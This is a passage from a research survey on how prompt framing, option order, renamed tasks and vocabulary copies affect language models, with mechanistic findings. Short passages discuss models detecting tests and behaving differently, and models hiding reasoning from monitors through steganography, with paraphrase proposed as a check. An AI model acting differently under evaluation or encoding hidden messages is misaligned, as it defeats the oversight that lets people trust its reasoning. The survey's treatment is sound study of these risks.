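| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid detail changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. The other two framings changed more decisions, but they may also have changed the content. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which gives the reader a different reason to remove or keep the post. The researchers also used each framing to push against the model's original choice, so these rates don't measure the effect of ordinary changes of emphasis.

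Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare prompts where the decision changed with prompts where it didn't, and found that the two groups diverged mainly in the middle to final layers. They conclude that the effect of framing doesn't arise in early layers. This doesn't follow, because the lens can miss information already present in early layers. Chen and colleagues' patching experiments detected the user's opinion around layer 12, while the lens showed no effect on the answer until after layer 16. Some late divergence is also inevitable, because changed decisions must differ from unchanged ones at the output.

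There is also some causal evidence. Hwang and colleagues combined an instruction to rely on core values with steering, and removed four directions that varied most with time and vividness framings. In Llama, this reduced the share of decisions that changed under time framing from 30.2% to 13.3%. With only the instruction and steering, the share was 45.6%, so the directions seem to matter at least when those two measures are used.

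### A test or real use

A prompt can also present the same task as a test or as a request from a real user. Researchers train probes to tell the two apart because a model might behave differently when it detects a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained such probes at all 80 layers of a model and compared them with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

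Those comparisons don't cover every difference in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), when real-use prompts were written in the style of a benchmark, standard probes classified over 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on paired prompts, in which format and purpose varied independently, learned to identify the purpose at every layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also built its probe from paired prompts, using 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic.

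Even matched pairs must use different words to indicate a test or real use, and a probe may detect only those words. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) tested this by comparing its probes with classifiers given only the wording. The wording explained a substantial part of what the probes detected, but the probes still performed above chance on framings they had not been trained on. Adding framing directions to the activations also somewhat changed the responses of several models, which the researchers describe as preliminary evidence.

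## What does a change of order alter inside the model?

Reordering a prompt changes some of a language model's activations, even when the order doesn't affect the correct answer. This happens because causal attention lets information pass only from earlier token positions to later ones. Experiments show that this restriction can lower accuracy, but it doesn't explain why models favour certain answer letters or do better when premises come in a certain order.

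### A syllogism in two orders

Suppose a prompt gives the premises "All dogs are mammals" and "All mammals have lungs", then asks whether all dogs have lungs.

| | Dogs first | Lungs first |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All dogs are mammals. | All mammals have lungs. |
| Second premise | All mammals have lungs. | All dogs are mammals. |
| Earliest word where the model can infer that dogs have lungs | "lungs" | "mammals", at the end |

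The activations for "All dogs are mammals" can contain information about lungs only if the premise about lungs comes first. Training can't change this, because activations can't draw on text that comes later in the prompt. The activations for the two orders can match only at positions after both premises, such as those of the question.

An attention head's output at the last position is a weighted sum,

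o = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where v_k is the information the head copies from position k and w_k is its weight. If both depend only on which token is at position k, reordering the earlier tokens just reorders the terms, and o stays the same. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves this for a head that attends by content alone and reads the original token vectors. After the first layer, however, the vectors at earlier positions have absorbed information from whatever came before them, so they differ between the two orders. Later layers have to extract the same content from different activations.

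Ignoring order completely would also be a defect. A single layer of such heads couldn't distinguish "All dogs are mammals" from "All mammals are dogs" when the same question follows. A good solver has to use the order of words within a premise but ignore the order of the premises.

### Options that come before the passage

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested how much this restriction matters in reading comprehension. Twenty-one models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters answered the same multiple-choice questions with the passage either before or after the question and options. The table shows accuracy (%) on a set with short passages, a set with longer ones, and all four sets together.

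| Prompt | SciQ (short) | RACE-M (longer) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 94.2 | 74.3 | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 60.9 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 86.9 | 49.6 | 54.5 |
| Passage last, option activations copied from the passage-first run | 87.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 91.8 | 63.6 | 62.8 |

Putting the passage last instead of first lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, to almost the same level as with no passage at all. The models could still reproduce the options accurately, so losing the options from memory doesn't explain the drop. Copying the option activations from the passage-first run into the middle and late layers recovered about 40% of the loss, and repeating the options after the passage recovered 56%. Both changes give the model a representation of the options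 that was computed after it processed the passage.

Ok and Lee argue that when the passage comes last, the model can compare the options with the evidence only at the final position. Causal attention does prevent the options from attending to the passage in this order, but the passage tokens can attend to the options, so the model could also make the comparison there. These models seem to do so poorly. The blocking result fits this view. Accuracy was 12 points lower with blocking than with the passage last, perhaps because with blocking neither the passage nor the options can attend directly to the other.

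Training may explain why the models use one route better. Ok and Lee reject this explanation because the loss was almost the same before and after instruction tuning, and five solved examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. However, both versions of a model share the same pretraining, so comparing them can't rule out a habit learned from ordinary text, such as reading a passage before questions about it.

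Models without the restriction provide further evidence. Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt with attention in both directions, lost only 2.3 points. BERT and similar models lost almost nothing, but they are a weaker comparison because they were trained mainly to fill in missing words and may have been guessing, in which case a change of order would barely affect their scores.

Writing out reasoning steps also helps, because the new tokens can attend to both the passage and the options. This cut the loss to 7.5 points in the 21 models and by 83% in a larger Gemini model.

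### A preference for a letter or a position

A model may favour whichever option comes first or whichever is labelled A. Most tests can't distinguish these preferences because the first option is always labelled A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D when the correct answer moved between the four positions, but notes that this doesn't show whether they avoided the letter or the last place. Printing the letters out of order would distinguish the two. The table shows what two models that ignore the content would choose in the marble problem.

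| Options as printed | Model that prefers the first option | Model that prefers the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| (A) 42, (B) 32 | 42 | 42 |
| (A) 32, (B) 42 | 32 | 32 |
| (B) 42, (A) 32 | 42 | 32 |
| (B) 32, (A) 42 | 32 | 42 |

Real models usually combine such a preference with some knowledge of the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model chose A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only in the original order, where A was "heat".

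| Option at A | Letter of "heat" | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In each of these rotations, the two remaining options received almost no probability. The model therefore gave substantial probability to whichever letter held "heat", but it gave more to A. One remedy is to estimate how much a model favours each letter in general and divide each letter's probability by that factor. If Phi-3-mini favoured A by a factor of 1.5 over the other letters, dividing 0.56 by 1.5 would give 0.37, and "heat" would score highest in the first two rows. In the third row, 0.68 would become 0.45, which is still higher than the 0.32 for "heat".

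To study this across many questions, Ok and colleagues asked each question once per rotation. A question whose answer never changes contributes one choice to every letter, so only changing answers can make the totals uneven. If F is the share of questions whose answer changes, and g is the share of those questions' choices that fall on a given letter, that letter's share f among all choices satisfies

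f − 1/K = F(g − 1/K),

where K is the number of options. So the overall imbalance between letters, measured as a standard deviation, is F times the imbalance among the changing answers. With four options, a model that changes its answer to 20% of questions, always choosing A on those, has the same overall imbalance as one that changes 60% and chooses A half the time, with the rest spread evenly. The imbalance is 0.087 in both cases.

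Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. Dividing out the models' letter preference spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters but hardly reduced their number. Answers changed mainly on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. Letter preference therefore helps explain which letter a model picks when it is uncertain, but removing an average preference doesn't make the model certain. Ok and colleagues studied only outputs, so we can't tell from their results which components cause either effect.

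### What favours A in GPT-2

An earlier study, *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024), did look for those components in the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and are tiny by current standards. On questions whose correct answer was never A, GPT-2 Large still chose A 98 to 100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 32 to 63% of the time.

Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each layer's MLP output at the last position and compared the score of A with that of the correct letter. The layers that most favoured A were late in the network, such as layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large (counting from 0). From the ten neurons that added the largest vectors within these layers, they kept those that raised A's score above the correct letter's by more than 4. They used a similar method to find attention heads, including two in layers 8 and 10 of GPT-2 Small that gave more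 weight to the A in the prompt than to the correct letter.

The vector from one neuron in GPT-2 Large translates into "A" and "An", and the vector from one in GPT-2 Medium translates into "a", "an" and "another". These neurons may help produce the common article "a" in ordinary prose and favour the letter A as a side effect. That would be a preference for a token rather than a position, but the experiment can't distinguish the two because A always came first.

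Li and Gao then edited the vectors v that the neurons add,

v_new = v − g(A) + 8g(correct letter),

where g is the output vector for a letter. After one such edit, GPT-2 Small answered every question from ARC-Challenge correctly. A model this small can't know that much science, so the edit almost certainly supplied the answers. For comparison, the unedited models averaged only 23 to 47% when the prompt included one or two solved examples. The edit shows that these neurons can control the chosen letter, but not that the model knew the right answer and the bias hid it.

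Swapping a head's attention between A and the correct letter worked less consistently. In GPT-2 Medium, it corrected over 90% of answers on a two-option task about names, but at most 28% on the other four tasks. The method also requires knowing the correct letter in advance.

Li and Gao leave larger models as an open question. Ok and colleagues cite other methods from 2024 and 2025 that reduce the bias by altering attention heads and MLP vectors or removing individual nodes. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) uses probes and activation interventions to study a related bias in where models place the correct answer when they write questions themselves. A model could have one bias without the other, because a model writing a question already has the answer and chooses where to put it.

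### How sensitive are newer models?

The best-known figures on option order come from *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023). The paper calculated the highest and lowest accuracy a model could reach if someone who knew the answers chose the order of the options for each question. On abstract algebra, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 27% to 80%. Across the five sets of questions, the gap between GPT-4's highest and lowest accuracy was 13 to 53 percentage points, while the gap for the older InstructGPT reached 74.

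These gaps describe a worst case, not the effect of a typical reordering. They can also include random variation. If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, each extra ordering adds another chance of a right or wrong answer. To measure this variation, Ok and colleagues compared reordering with repeating the same prompt in three recent closed models, using 535 questions from five MMLU subjects, including abstract algebra.

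| Model | Answers that changed when the prompt was repeated | Answers that changed when the options were reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers detectably more often after reordering, and order seems to have little effect of its own in the other two models. The 2023 and 2026 figures come from different measures and questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Open-weight models remain more sensitive to order. On benchmarks with at least three options, their accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter was assigned to every correct answer.

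### Reordered premises

Order also affects how well models solve reasoning problems without answer options. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models did best when the premises followed the steps of the solution. Performance fell by over 30% when solving the problem required going back and forth between premises. People prefer the same order, but changing it affects them much less.

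Causal attention is a possible explanation. When the premises appear in the order the proof uses them, the model can combine each one with what it has concluded so far. When they are scattered, the model can't use some of them until it reads a later one, and by then it has already encoded them in isolation. But causal attention doesn't determine which order should be harder. In the syllogism about dogs, the model can reach the conclusion at the end of the second premise, whichever premise comes first.

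Results on short inferences suggest that the effect of order also depends on what a model has learned. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested inferences such as "Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Therefore, Tweety flies." Reversing two premises helped some models and hurt others, although causal attention restricts all of them in the same way. Code Llama 13B's accuracy rose from 0% to about 80%. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score far above 0%, so the new order may have changed the model's tendency to answer "no" more than its ability to reason.

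Reversing premises can also prevent mistakes. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 problems designed to trigger errors that people make. One such error is to conclude from "She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic" and "She is quiet" that she is clever. This doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic. According to the theory behind the problems, people treat the first premise as a question about which alternative is true, take the second as the answer, and discard the other alternative too early.

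Reversing the order of the premises turned 20 to 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. The rate was 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4.5. These percentages cover only problems the models got wrong the first time, so some of the answers might have been corrected without the reversal. Asking the same questions again in the original order would show how many.

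Richardson and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models, and no published study seems to have traced the effect of premise order through their activations. Ok and Lee's patching method could be adapted to do this. Researchers would copy the activations for each premise from a run in proof order into a run with shuffled premises, leaving out positions where the model could already have inferred the final answer. If accuracy recovered, shuffling would have harmed how the model encodes the premises. If it didn't, the problem would more likely be in how later positions combine the premises.

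### Making a model ignore order

A model can guarantee the same answer for every order of the options only if it treats them symmetrically. Ordinary models don't, because they number the positions and let later options attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes both the position numbers and the attention mask for inputs that contain sets, such as a list of options. Reordering the options then reorders their activations in the same way after each layer, without changing the values, and the model's final output stays the same.

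*RoToR* (2025) describes two earlier approaches and their drawbacks. PCW removes attention between segments, so the model can't compare two options until a later position, and isolated premises would have the same problem. PINE keeps attention between segments but renumbers them separately for each query, attention head and layer, which complicates processing. Both give the model patterns of attention or position numbers that differ from those in its training. Some lists also depend on their order, for instance if one option is "both A and B", so *RoToR* includes a way to route each input to either an ordinary model or an order-invariant one.

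Another approach is to drop causal attention. Diffusion language models fill in missing tokens across a whole text, and every position can attend to every other. In tests on synthetic reasoning chains, *C²DLM* (2025) found that diffusion models were robust to shuffled steps but notably worse than ordinary models when the steps were in their normal order. The study attributes this to training without a fixed order, which makes the model learn many prediction tasks at once.

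One can also leave the model unchanged and combine its answers to several orderings. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, which takes twice as many runs. The model stopped changing its answer on about 16% of all questions, but it settled on a wrong option in about two in five of those. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

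## What do disguised and rule-changed tasks reveal about memorised formats?

Language models often lose much of their accuracy when a familiar problem has new names or one changed rule. Part of this loss seems to come from learned patterns that fit only the familiar version. But unfamiliar versions can also take more work to solve, and the experiments only partly separate the two causes.

If a model has learned a general procedure, renaming the objects in a problem should barely lower its accuracy, because every step stays the same. Changing a rule should lower accuracy only to the extent that the new rule is harder. If the model has instead learned a habit that works only in the usual version, its accuracy should fall much more, and many of its wrong answers should be the right answers to the usual version.

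### One sum in two bases

36 + 48 is 84 in base 10 but 85 in base 9, where a column carries at nine, so 6 + 8 is written as 15 (one nine and five ones).

| Answer given in base 9 | How a model could reach it |
|---|---|
| 85 | It carries at nine |
| 84 | It adds as if in base 10 |
| 77 | It converts both numbers to base 10 (33 + 44), adds them and forgets to convert back |

A wrong answer of 84 suggests that the model defaulted to base 10, while 77 suggests that it used the correct base but missed a step.

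Such a habit could come from neurons like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, rather than from a memorised table of sums. These neurons respond to patterns that depend on the base, such as a result's last digit. A neuron that promotes results ending in 4 when the inputs end in 6 and 8 supports the right answer in base 10 but a wrong one in base 9. Switching off such neurons while a model adds in base 9 would show whether they cause answers like 84.

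### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this inference to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, drawing, music and chess. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on an ordinary and a counterfactual version of each task.

A model might fail the counterfactual version just because it misunderstood the new rule, so each task included a comprehension check, an easier question about the same rule. For addition, the model had to give the number that comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy (%) when it reasoned step by step.

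| Task | Changed rule | Ordinary | Changed | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
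| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| The card game SET | A different rule for the number of symbols | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often failed to apply it. Its chess score was close to the 50% it would get by guessing. Its performance dropped least on logical deduction, perhaps because only the premises change there, not the rules of inference.

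GPT-4's accuracy on the two versions also tended to rise and fall together. The guitar chords it fingered more accurately in standard tuning were mostly the same ones it fingered more accurately in altered tunings, and longer sums were harder in both bases.

| Digits in each number | Base 10 (%) | Base 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| 3 | 87.1 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 83.4 | 14.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from these correlations that some of the models' reasoning transfers to the changed versions, so reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also interpret the slower decline in base 10 accuracy as the numbers get longer as a sign of memorisation. But a constant error rate could explain much of the steeper decline in base 9. If GPT-4 got each column right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums, close to its actual scores.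 It would also solve 24% of three-digit sums, which is lower than its actual score.

### Harder or just less familiar?

The changed tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have more digits on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. In one music task, the model must name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

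Comparing two changed rules helps to separate difficulty from familiarity. Addition in base 8 should be about as hard as in base 9, and it requires carrying slightly more often, but base 8 is more common in texts about computing. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9, and all four models did better in the common bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11. Familiarity therefore matters a lot, although this could reflect practice with the procedure rather than memory of particular sums.

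PaLM-2's results on the compass task also suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. It scored 84% on the ordinary version and 91% with the directions rotated by 180°. GPT-4 scored 9% on the rotated version, but the task is unlikely to be too hard for GPT-4 if a generally weaker model can do it this well.

GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 also rose when the prompt contained solved examples, from 38.6% with none to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with 16. Wu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy remained below that in base 10 and that the gains were levelling off. But examples in a prompt don't retrain a model, so GPT-4 must already have had much of the ability it needed. The score without examples therefore reflects how readily GPT-4 used that ability as well as whether it had it.

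People can also struggle with unfamiliar versions of a problem, as the monster puzzles showed, so a lower score alone can't distinguish memorising from reasoning. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to the new rules with enough time, but they didn't test this.

### New numbers and newer models

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, tested a milder change by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Models were more accurate with new names than with new numbers. In a related test, adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Versions with new numbers have new answers, so they are not equivalent to the originals. They test whether a model has memorised a published problem, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

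Both studies used models that are now old. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, included the number-base problems in a test of newer models. The first stage of the test asked the model to identify the variables in the problem, including the one that changes. GPT-5 scored 82 to 88 out of 100 on the four kinds of variable in the arithmetic problems, and Gemini 2.5 scored 63 to 77. These scores measure how well a model understands the set-up, but GPT-4's high score on the comprehension check suggests that a model can recognise that the base has changed and still carry at ten.

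### Science problems with the same outline

Another way to look for a general procedure is to keep the steps of a solution and change the knowledge they require. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, collected 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in a pair come from different sciences but are meant to have the same logical structure. One published pair looks like this:

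| | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the pressure of 2.0 mol of an ideal gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres? | What is the pH of a weak acid with concentration 0.10 M and dissociation constant 1.8 × 10⁻⁵? |
| Formula | P = nRT / V | pH = −log √(K_a C) |
| Answer | 1.00 atm | 2.87 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems, and a panel of three language models, including Claude, checked them. Two human experts reviewed a sample of 50 candidates and agreed with each other on 42. The panel had accepted about 17 of those 42, and the experts rejected one of them.

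Abdaljalil and colleagues then compared models with and without extended reasoning. Two of the five comparisons switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and the other three used different models. A problem counted as a gain if the reasoning version solved it and the standard version didn't. Across all five, 69 pairs of problems contained at least one gain, and 63 of those contained only one. The researchers conclude that, on short problems like these, extended reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts and doesn't improve their ability to carry out the steps.

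The pairs are not similar enough to support this. The gas problem needs multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. They share only the general steps of recalling a formula, inserting the values and calculating. A model that is bad at logarithms could know both formulas and still solve only the gas problem.

We should also expect one-sided gains when gains are rare. If each comparison's gains had fallen on problems at random, about two pairs would have improved on both problems. Six did, which suggests, if anything, that related problems tend to improve together. A gain is also one-sided if the standard model had already solved the other problem, since a solved problem can't improve. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge part of this issue and describe their figure as an upper bound on the role of knowledge.

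Reasoning may not have caused many of the gains. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had previously failed but failed 20 it had previously solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Such balanced changes could come from random variation. About 23% of all requests in the study also produced no valid response, which may have lowered the scores of models that write long answers.

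### A planning puzzle with misleading names

Some disguised puzzles stay much closer to the original, keeping every rule and changing only the words. In Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange blocks into stacks. It can hold one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the puzzle's terms with unrelated words.

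| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Put down A | Succumb A |
| Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| C is on top of A | C craves A |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |

Every plan in one version translates word for word into a plan in the other, so the two versions are isomorphs. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested several models on 300 four-block puzzles.

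| Model | Ordinary names (%) | Mystery names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 35 |

QwQ-32B, an open-weight model trained to write long reasoning before answering, did best with the new names but still lost about 60 percentage points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may lose less.

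The choice of names mattered a great deal. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 19 other sets of names on QwQ.

| Names for "pick up" and "put down" | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whisper, banish | 48 |
| Flixate, grample (invented words) | 29 |
| Prosecute, acquit | 14 |
| Release, grasp | 7 |
| Plant, harvest | 5 |

Accuracy was only 29% with the invented words, even though they have no usual meaning to mislead the model, so losing the familiar names seems to lower accuracy by itself. Names with strong meanings can lower it further, especially when they reverse the real actions, as with "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a set of related words, such as gardening terms, makes it harder for the model to ignore their usual meanings. Accuracy reached 65% with one set of random letter strings, but in that case QwQ recognised the puzzle as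 Blocksworld and translated the terms back.

Names may not account for the whole loss. The ordinary prompt gives the rules in sentences, while the mystery prompt lists the facts that must be true before and after each action. QwQ also wrote about 16,000 tokens per mystery puzzle and 3,600 per ordinary one. Longer reasoning leaves more room for mistakes, and some attempts may have reached the limit of about 24,600 tokens before finishing.

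### How the renamed actions change inside the model

To follow what "attack" comes to mean during this reasoning, Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted a vector for each action in three steps.

1. They took QwQ's reasoning on a batch of puzzles and, every 200 tokens, looked for recent mentions of the action. They averaged the residual stream over these mentions at a given layer to get a vector r_a for action a.
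2. They subtracted the average over all the actions with the same set of names, which removes whatever those vectors have in common.
3. They averaged the resulting vectors for the same action across different sets of names. For example, they combined "attack", "illuminate" and "swim", which all stand for "pick up".

The last step works like Yuan and Su's averaging over prose, formulas and code. It should cancel the effects of individual words and keep what the renamed actions share.

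Vectors for the same action under different names grew more alike as QwQ reasoned, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. Around that point, the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. Vectors from ordinary Blocksworld had almost no similarity to the mystery vectors at first, but they also grew more alike over time. So the model gradually comes to represent "attack" and "pick up" with similar vectors, at least once the average over all actions has been removed.

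Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that vectors for different actions became increasingly dissimilar, which they interpret as the model actively distinguishing between the actions. However, the subtraction in step 2 makes this almost inevitable, because it forces the four centred vectors to add up to zero. If a vector's similarity to the average for its own action rises to 0.6, its similarity to the other three averages must fall to about −0.2, assuming all the averages have similar lengths.

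A model doesn't seem to need training for long reasoning to form these representations. When QwQ's base model, which lacks that training, read the reasoning QwQ had written, its vectors converged similarly but slightly more slowly. Yet the base model solved none of the mystery puzzles itself, so forming the right representation while reading another model's reasoning is evidently not enough to produce a solution. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have the advantage of writing the long text in which these representations can develop.

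### Does injecting the vectors help?

If the later vectors help QwQ to solve puzzles, supplying them earlier should raise its accuracy. The researchers extracted vectors at token 7,000 from 40 solved puzzles, then injected them into the reasoning on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each mention of an action or a fact such as "craves", they replaced the activation h at one layer with

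h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the matching vector, and rescaled the result to the original length of h.

| Names | Vectors injected | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Remaining gap to ordinary Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" set, best layer | From the same names | 33 | 43 | 53 points |
| "Attack" set, best layer | Averaged across names | 33 | 44 | 52 points |
| Average of 14 sets, layer 20 | Averaged across names | 25 | 27 | 69 points |

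The injection closed about a sixth of the gap for the "attack" names, but less than a thirtieth on average across all the sets.

The larger gain is probably too optimistic because the researchers picked the best of four layers using the same puzzles they report results on. Picking the best layer for each set of names gives an average gain of 4.0 points with the averaged vectors, while using layer 20 throughout gives 1.8. Three of the eight combinations of layer and vector type were statistically significant, but none would be after a standard correction for eight tests.

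Several controls help to show whether the content of the vectors matters.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Inject random vectors | Accuracy rose in layers up to about 10 but fell by 0.4 points at layer 20 |
| Inject each action's vector at a different action | Accuracy fell in the middle layers but rose from layer 30 onwards, about as much as with the right vectors |
| Replace the activations with averaged vectors for the right or the wrong actions | The right vectors gave higher accuracy |
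| Subtract the right or the wrong vectors | Subtracting the right ones lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more |

The gains from random vectors in early layers fit the idea that the names' usual meanings interfere, since noise could weaken those meanings. The best evidence that the vectors' content matters comes from layer 20, where the correct vectors helped and random ones didn't. In later layers, a typical action vector may help regardless of which action it belongs to.

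The replacement test is weaker evidence that QwQ can reason with abstract vectors alone. The model kept reasonable accuracy even when a single vector replaced all the actions, so it must be able to work out each action from other information, perhaps the surrounding words or text outside the altered passage.

These results suggest that the abstract representations help slightly to solve the puzzles. Their true contribution could be larger, because the injection altered only 1,000 tokens of a much longer text, at one layer. The experiments leave most of the gap between ordinary and mystery names unexplained. QwQ might still confuse the names at other points, or it might represent the actions well and make mistakes in planning.

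### Rewording a model's own reasoning

Since QwQ's representations develop as it writes, its written reasoning seems to help it solve the problem. A model might depend only on the meaning of that text, or also on its exact wording. To test this, researchers could stop a model partway through a problem, have another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, and let the first model continue from the paraphrase.

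The result would help show whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through human-readable text. The measure counts ordinary written reasoning as readable because the model first learned its words from human writing, even if later training makes the reasoning hard to follow. It therefore can't show whether a model uses its words the way a reader would understand them.

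A model could in principle hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model might learn to do this from the outputs of another model that can do more of its reasoning out of sight. Paraphrasing would probably destroy such a code, so if accuracy stayed the same after a thorough paraphrase, the model would be unlikely to depend on one.

A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret. The paraphrase might lose a number or a condition, as some reworded test questions did. It might also remove words such as "wait", which can lead a model to check its work. Researchers would need to confirm that the paraphrase kept every step and compare it with one that also kept these words.

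It is unclear how well reasoning models tolerate such paraphrases. In the Blocksworld study, the base model formed similar representations from reasoning it hadn't written, which is slight evidence that they might. But QwQ was developed from that base model, so the two may respond to the same wording in the same way.

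## Why do models learn the same content twice, and can training merge the copies?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and a model can predict English from English and Python from Python without connecting the two. In controlled experiments, small models often learned equivalent forms separately even when a shared representation would have given better predictions. Further training can make a model's answers agree more across forms, but answers can agree even when they are wrong or come from separate mechanisms.

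### Why prediction doesn't force a merger

Suppose half of a model's training text is English and half is Python. The training loss is

L = ½ L_English + ½ L_Python,

where each term is the average of −log P(next token) over one kind of text. Neither term compares the activations for an English problem with those for its Python version. If the model has enough neurons to predict each kind of text well on its own, merging the two won't lower the loss.

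Merging the copies saves capacity, which is limited. Suppose an addition circuit takes 200 neurons, and converting each version of the problem to and from a common code takes another 40. Two separate circuits need 400 neurons and a shared one needs 280, so merging frees 120 for predicting other text. But training changes a model in small steps, and a half-merged circuit might predict worse than two separate ones, in which case training may never reach the shared circuit.

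### The same text in several vocabularies

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) tests whether models learn the same content more than once. It defines *compartmentalization* as a model treating c presentations of the same underlying structure as partly or completely distinct, so that it needs up to c representations of that structure.

To create an extreme case, they made c copies of a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens. If "apple" is token 500 in one copy, it is token 16,884 in the next. They then trained models with about 1 million to 1 billion parameters on English web text, dividing the text equally among the copies. The copies had the same grammar and statistics, but nothing in the token numbers revealed which tokens matched.

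More copies slowed learning. A 42-million-parameter model took five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight vocabularies as with one. Its final loss was also higher, even though the extra vocabularies added parameters. In a 14.7-million-parameter model, two vocabularies raised the loss by 0.154, so the probability it gave the correct token was about 14% lower on average (geometric mean).

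Adding a second vocabulary made the model learn English less efficiently when that vocabulary contained Russian or more English, but not when it contained random tokens. The model therefore seems to use capacity on text that has structure to learn.

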